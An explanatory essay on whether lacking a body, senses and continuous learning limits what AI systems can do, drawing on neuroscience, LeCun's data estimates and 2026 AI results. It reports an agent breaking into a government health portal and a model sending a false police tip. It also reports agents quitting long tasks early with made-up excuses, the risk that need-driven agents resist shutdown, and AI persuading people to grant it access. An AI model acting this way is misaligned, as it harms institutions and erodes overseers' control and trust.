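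As far as is publicly known, no leading general-purpose model updates its weights while people use it. Compaction, context editing and memory files change the model's input, not its weights. In July 2026, Pezzulo and colleagues still listed continual learning among the field's significant challenges. Companies also have practical reasons to keep the weights fixed. They can test one set of weights before release, serve everyone from identical copies, and avoid the risk that what one user teaches the model will reach another user.

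Tab, a narrower product that suggests a programmer's next edit, has come closer to learning continuously from use. In 2025 the software company Cursor described how it trained Tab's model on whether people accepted its suggestions. Releasing a new version and collecting data for the next took about two hours. However, Cursor trained the model centrally and gave everyone the same version.

### Active without a task

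A brain is active even when nothing is happening to it. Pezzulo and colleagues discuss recordings from 109 neurons of a *C. elegans* worm held still in a tiny channel. The activity kept passing through patterns that accompany crawling forward, reversing and turning in a freely moving worm. Because the worm couldn't move, feedback from movement can't explain these patterns. The patterns suggest that its nervous system contains a largely built-in model of the ways it can move.

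In larger brains, spontaneous activity uses much of the energy supply. When a rat rests, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region important for memory and navigation, replay sequences that represent routes through its surroundings. Researchers link this replay to planning and to forming lasting memories of recent experiences. Pezzulo and colleagues also describe a broader theory that spontaneous activity represents what the animal expects of the world and gradually adjusts to its surroundings.

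An ordinary language model computes only when software calls it. If a user returns to a conversation after a week, the model has not processed it in the meantime. Software may have used the same weights to answer millions of other people that week, but nothing from those exchanges is added to the conversation.

Developers can use some of this idle time. In *Sleep-time Compute* (2025), Kevin Lin, Charlie Snell and colleagues had a model study background material and write down useful conclusions before it received any questions. On two sets of mathematics problems, the model then needed about a fifth as much computation at question time to reach the same accuracy. The benefit was larger when the questions were easier to predict.

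Some agents now start work without waiting for a message. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months*, the software developer Holloran (2026) describes a small computer that uses a timer to start a Claude Code session five times a day to work on eight of his projects. The agent sorts reported problems, repairs failed builds and adds features he requested the night before. Holloran then reviews and merges the results. The agent exists only as files between sessions, and each new session continues from whatever has changed.

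Live voice models are closer to continuous activity, since a full-duplex model keeps computing through silences. But it stops when the session ends, and GPT-Live has to condense long conversations while they are still in progress.

### Hunger, temperature and fatigue

Animals also have to keep their internal conditions within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis. It works by negative feedback, in which the body detects that something has moved out of range and acts to bring it back. People shiver and send less blood to the skin when they get too cold, and sweat when they get too hot.

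Some of this regulation works by changing behaviour. The body can't make its own food, so when its energy runs low, hunger makes the animal look for some. Tiredness works in a similar way. A chemical called adenosine builds up in the brain during waking hours and makes a person sleepy, then falls again during sleep. (Caffeine keeps people alert by blocking its effects.)

Such states last for hours and change how an animal responds to the same thing. Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin expressed this mathematically in 2014. In the simplest version, the animal's need, D, is the distance between a variable's current level and its ideal level, and

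reward = D before acting − D after acting

Suppose the ideal energy level is 50 and a meal adds 10. An animal at 30 moves to 40, so its need falls from 20 to 10 and the meal is worth +10. An animal at 50 moves to 60, and the same meal is worth −10.

Deployed language models can sound tired, although nothing in them wears out during a long session. Mishra-Sharma notes that agents sometimes stop before finishing a long task, with excuses such as "It's getting late, let's pick back up again tomorrow?" The model has presumably learned this excuse from people. He suggests using a program that repeatedly prompts the agent to confirm whether it has really finished.

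### Should models have internal needs?

In October 2025, Kadambi and colleagues proposed giving multimodal models lasting variables such as energy, heat stress and arousal. These would change over time and affect the models' rewards, much as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula. The models would also need feedback from higher layers to the input, and training data that includes signals from a simulated body.

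Body signals help people remember what was important to them, so Kadambi and colleagues think internal variables might help a model organise its memories. People also use knowledge of their own bodies to understand what others are doing and feeling, and the researchers think a model with similar knowledge would generalise better. They also think that models affected by one another's needs would be more cooperative and so safer.

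The evidence comes from much smaller systems. Some image-classifying networks became more efficient when they also learned to predict their own internal activity, but predicting a state is different from having to regulate it. In simulations, agents with internal needs helped each other only when one agent's state depended on the other's. Kadambi and colleagues also point to models' trouble with figures made of moving dots. This is weak support, because later models improved at the task without having internal needs.

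The simulations also suggest a risk, because needs alone didn't make the agents helpful. Kadambi and colleagues propose a test that would reward an agent for putting its energy supply ahead of its task, but an agent that learned to do this could also have a reason to resist being switched off. Any gain in safety would depend on tying the agent's needs to people's welfare, and nobody has shown how to do that in a large model.

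Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, has something a little like a dwindling energy supply. Anthropic's software gives it a count of how much of its context window is left after each tool call. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the model tended to finish tasks too early as the limit approached, so engineers added resets that gave it a fresh window. Anthropic's newer models don't receive the count.

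## Do these limits restrict what AI systems can do in the world?

The gaps in sensing, acting and feedback are real, but it takes a further argument to show that they limit what AI systems can do. In steps, it runs:

1. Acting capably in the world requires rich closed-loop contact with it.
2. Current AI systems lack that contact.
3. Therefore their capacity to act in the world is limited.

The opening premise could mean that a system needs such contact to learn how the world works, or that it needs the contact at the moment it acts. One claim can be true when the other is false. In his later years, the physicist Stephen Hawking controlled his speech software with a cheek muscle and at times managed only about one word a minute (less than 0.1 bits per second). He kept writing and lecturing because software and other people supplied almost all the movements. But he could still see and hear,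 and he had learned about the world with a working body, so his case shows only that someone with that background can do a great deal with very slow output.

Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that a body is necessary, though not sufficient, for general intelligence, partly because every agent that people agree is intelligent has one. This is weak support, because all those agents are also made of living cells, so the same reasoning would rule out computers altogether. They add that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and that a body might make it actual. This distinction matters little for what a system can do, since a proof can be correct whether the intelligence that produced it is simulated or actual.

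### What a four-year-old has seen

Yann LeCun makes the best-known case about learning. He shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, and now runs AMI, a company that builds alternatives to language models. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, compared a language model's training text with what a child sees in its first four years:

16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million optic nerve fibres × 10 bytes per second ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes

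The text came to 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to finish it, yet the child had received about 50 times as much data. LeCun concluded that people learn most of what they know by observing the world and interacting with it, and that text carries too little information to replace this.

LeCun (2025), in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, repeated the comparison with new numbers:

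| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes per second in each optic nerve fibre | 10 | 1 |
| Child's total, in bytes | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ |
| Training text, in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | 9 × 10¹³ |
| Child's data divided by the model's | about 50 | about 1.2 |

The newer figure for the eye is better. Koch and colleagues measured 6 to 13 bits per second, or about 0.8 to 1.6 bytes, in each cell that feeds the optic nerve. Ten bytes per second would require nearly every fibre to carry data at close to its maximum rate all day. LeCun's estimate for the text had also grown, because developers were training on more of it and he now counted three bytes per token instead of two. By July 2026 he was describing the amounts of visual data and text as roughly equal, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

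Both totals also include a lot of repetition. A child's two eyes send nearly the same picture, and much of what they see in four years is the same few rooms. LeCun counts 24 bits for each token of text, which carries only about 5 bits of information. Nobody has measured how far four years of sight would compress, so we don't know which total would be larger without the repetition.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, the host objected that language is already compressed, since people have put what they learned about the world into words. LeCun replied that language only approximately describes what people perceive and imagine, and that intelligence needs to be grounded in some reality, though that reality could be simulated.

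Children born blind are a harder problem for the argument that children's advantage over language models comes from the volume of data their senses deliver. On Zimmermann's old estimates, touch and hearing together deliver about 1.1 million bits per second, or 8 × 10¹² bytes over 16,000 hours. That is less than a tenth of the training text in LeCun's newer comparison. The estimates are rough, but blind children clearly learn that dropped things fall and how to find their way around a house. Their advantage can't come from receiving more bytes. A better explanation is that they act and then feel what happens.

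Children do seem to have some advantage in learning language, since language models receive 10,000 to 100,000 times more of it than children do (Frank, 2023). Frank suggests that children may need less because they already have some concepts, connect words with what they perceive, or learn by talking with people. Rich senses are therefore one of several possible explanations.

LeCun also notes in his slides that people upload about 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. Video is therefore plentiful, and he proposes training networks on it to predict an abstract description of what comes next rather than every pixel. A network trained this way has no body and touches nothing, so his comparison is a much clearer argument against learning mainly from text than for giving AI systems bodies.

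### Learning by doing

Pezzulo and colleagues' case for bodies is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting bytes. Their example is a request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. A person has already handled and broken things, and connects the word "fragile" with that experience. Developers of robot policies usually work in the opposite order, starting with a network trained on text and then adding images and movements.

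They also describe navigation circuits in the brain that seem to serve abstract thought. In one experiment, rats held down a lever while a tone changed in pitch and released it when the tone reached a target pitch. Some cells that normally respond to places responded to particular pitches. Researchers have found a related pattern in people comparing fictional characters by competence and popularity. If abstract thought reuses navigation circuits, a machine that has never moved may lack something such thought depends on.

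Acting also lets a learner test its guesses. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026) discusses eight-month-old babies who drop toy after toy from a high chair and watch them fall. A baby who only watched other people might take longer to learn that everything falls when dropped.

But there may be other ways to understand the world than the way animals came to understand it. LeCun himself cites astronomy as a case where people learned to predict events they could not influence. Pezzulo and colleagues accept that active and passive learning might lead to similar representations of some things, such as space. They say it is unclear whether the features they describe are essential to intelligence or incidental.

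Language models may also get some of their contact with the world second-hand. Xie and Alanwar mention a proposal that these models approximate a "collective world model" built up through human experience and recorded in language. A model may therefore learn from text that cups break, without having to break one. This works best for things that people can put into words. Few people could describe how they keep hold of a wet glass, so text is a poor source for that skill.

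### Easy for people, hard for machines

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or checkers, but could hardly match "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". He argued that animals have had hundreds of millions of years to evolve good vision and movement, while abstract thought is recent and only seems hard because people haven't mastered it. LeCun often cites Moravec's observation, and his modern version is that AI can pass the bar exam but can't clear a dinner table the way a ten-year-old can.

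Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) objects that nobody has tested the claim on a fair sample of tasks. Thousands of tasks, such as noughts and crosses, are easy for both people and computers, and many others, such as predicting share prices, are hard for both. Researchers seldom discuss either kind and concentrate on tasks where people and machines differ, which makes those differences look like a pattern.

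Narayanan also points out that researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after object recognition improved dramatically around 2012. He warns that the paradox gives people false comfort about robots, because a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics.

Results from late 2026 fit his warning. GPT-6 Astra now reads text in images as well as people do, but it failed in all 11 attempts to insert a plug with a robot arm. Moravec's observation still describes much of what robots can't do, but it is a poor guide to how long those limits will last. LeCun's 2024 slides listed reasoning, planning, mathematics and tool use among the things language models were not good for, and models have since improved greatly at all four.

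### How much contact is enough?

LeCun has a separate argument against long tasks. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking an answer off course, and the errors are independent. Then the chance that an answer of n tokens is still correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a 1% chance of making the answer wrong, a 1,000-token answer has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being right. In his 2025 slides, LeCun says this problem can't be fixed without a major redesign.

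The formula assumes that the system never corrects its mistakes. Suppose each of the 1,000 steps is part of a computer program, and tests catch 99 of every 100 errors in time for the model to fix them. The effective error rate falls to 0.01%, and the chance of completing all 1,000 steps rises to about 90%. Real errors aren't independent, and tests miss some kinds far more often than others, but the example shows why feedback makes such a difference.

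The argument's opening premise is partly right. In long tasks, a model does need to act, get feedback from something outside itself, and adjust, but the feedback doesn't have to carry much information. An error message may contain only a few hundred bits, and that is enough if it is relevant and arrives in time.

Human work often depends on channels that carry just as little information. People make deliberate choices at roughly ten bits per second, and speech carries about 39. A judge can change someone's life with a few pages of text, and a manager can close a factory with an email, while other people do the physical work that follows. An AI system that can read, write and use a computer has access to the same channels, although institutions may not give its messages the same authority.

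### What systems did through text and software in 2026

In April 2026, LeCun said that systems which manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). But fluent wording can't get a false proof past a proof checker. In November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs come with versions for the proof checker Lean.

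An AI system can prove a theorem without changing anything outside the computer, so a proof is weak evidence that it can act in the world. It is much stronger evidence that advanced abstract reasoning doesn't require a body of one's own. Writing software is closer to acting in the world, because other people and machines depend on the software. Models now often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and Mishra-Sharma's cosmology agent worked for several days with little more than a computer and two files of notes.

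Text can also change what people do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

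The AI systems moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did. The 56 debaters included four world champions. They had picked the issues and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. In a separate experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

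Everyone in the study communicated by text, and much of the AI systems' advantage came from speed. The debaters wrote replies of 54 words in about 95 seconds, while the AI systems answered with 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited an AI system to about 51 words every 92 seconds, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Assuming five bits per word, both were then sending about 3 bits per second.

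Typed conversation also suits AI systems unusually well, whereas a canvasser on a doorstep can use their face and voice, and can see when somebody is about to close the door. The study collected opinion ratings straight after the conversation, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasted. It also doesn't show that people would do difficult or dangerous work because a chatbot asked them to. Ordinary jobs may not require persuasion, since anyone with an account and some money can order a delivery online.

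The Transmitter's essay on embodiment opens with Krang, a cartoon villain who is a brain without a body, to explain why brains need bodies. But Krang gets his body by asking another villain to build it, so the example also shows that a brain without a body can get things done by talking to others.

### Unintended actions

Some of the clearest evidence of what AI systems can do in the world comes from accidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) when it broke into the Australian government's portal for Medicare statistics and gained access to public and non-public files (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The incident may also have affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, 2026).

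Anthropic reported in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and the company's own use. In one case, covered by Fortune, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a police website in Philadelphia. The tip ended up as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal.

These incidents show that a system without eyes, hands or a lasting internal state can affect institutions that never agreed to deal with it. They are not evidence that agents can cause a disaster, because they did little direct damage, as far as anyone has reported. The amount of information involved is also a bad guide to the possible harm. A 50-word tip contains about 250 bits, but detectives who believed it could spend weeks on it.

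### Where the missing contact still matters

Whether a system can do a task depends heavily on how soon it needs feedback, and from where. These are rough figures for five tasks:

| Task | Necessary feedback | Time between corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a computer-checked proof | Messages from the proof checker | No fixed limit |
| Persuading somebody by text | The other person's replies | About two minutes |
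| Designing a protein | Laboratory tests | Days or weeks |
| Holding an object that starts to slip | Touch | Less than a tenth of a second |
| Controlling a robot's legs | Joint positions and balance | About 12 milliseconds |

General-purpose models can get the feedback they need for proofs and text conversations by themselves. They react too slowly to hold a slipping object or control legs, so they have to rely on a trained controller or a program written in advance for these tasks. Current systems still can't handle an unexpected event that requires both fresh judgement and a response within a tenth of a second.

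Protein design doesn't require quick reactions, but it does require laboratory tests. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that some proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs attached to their targets in such tests. About 11% of the designs did so, according to UA.News, which summarised a report in Nature. Somebody had to make and test the proteins to find out which ones worked. Such tests take days, and a faster model can't shorten them. A scientist faces the same delay but can usually go to the bench and see what went wrong.

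A model can act through people, but only with the skills they already have. It could direct a trained electrician to rewire a house, but it could not talk a beginner through delicate surgery, because spoken instructions are too slow and vague to replace what a surgeon's hands feel. People also cost money, get tired and may refuse. This leaves a great deal of work that AI systems can't do alone in late 2026, including most nursing, building and repair work.

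The original argument holds for this kind of work, but not for action in general, because a large share of important work needs only text, software and feedback within a few minutes.

### Testing a model and testing a system

If tools and people can fill in for missing senses and movements, a model's abilities depend on what developers and users connect it to. In the robot experiments, a cursor for measuring distances made Claude Mythos Preview about five times as successful, and a robot policy and some notes more than tripled GPT-6 Astra's success rate, with no change to either model's weights.

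An evaluator who tests a model only without tools can badly understate the risk. The results can also go out of date without any new training if somebody later connects the model to a better tool. A sensible assessment would test the model with the tools it will have after release and with others that users could easily add. It would also test how much the model can do by asking people for help, and repeat the tests when important new tools appear.

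In the Medicare case, OpenAI's agent reached files that the public was not supposed to see. Because an agent may be able to reach more than its developers intend, evaluators also need to establish both what access it is meant to have and what it can actually reach.

Tests of a model can also overstate what a system built on it can do. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses the big gap between models and products, and says that evaluating a model doesn't show whether a product is useful. A model may also do worse with more equipment. Several language models made a good robot policy less successful by overriding its movements. Evaluators therefore have to test each combination of model and equipment, because they can't infer its abilities from those of its parts.

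### Is dependence on access a limit in itself?

A good objection to treating a model's tools as part of its abilities is that people can take the tools away. A cat's senses and muscles are part of its body, but an AI system depends on people for its internet connection, its accounts, its robot arms and the computers it runs on. If they withhold these, it can do nothing. On this view, the lack of a body is an important limit because it leaves people in control.

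LeCun expects something similar for science. He told Manyika that AI systems will work like a staff of research assistants, perhaps smarter than the scientists who direct them, and that people will still be "their boss". Anthropic exercised this kind of control in October, when it found the unintended actions and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. People can't take away an animal's ability to open doors in the same way once it has learned how.

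Withholding access is a real safeguard, but it limits what a system is allowed to do more than what it is able to do, and developers can change permissions quickly. They also face steady pressure to extend them, because an agent that can't use a browser or send an email is worth much less to the company that pays for it. One company's caution may not help much if a competitor offers a similar model with fewer restrictions. And if AI systems can out-argue champion debaters, some of them may be able to persuade people to give them more access.

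Withholding access also requires somebody to notice the problem. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that OpenAI took months to disclose the Medicare breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) uses emails and texts to show further delays and worries within the Australian government. Australian officials never decided to give the agent access to those files, and for months OpenAI did not warn them that there was any access to revoke.
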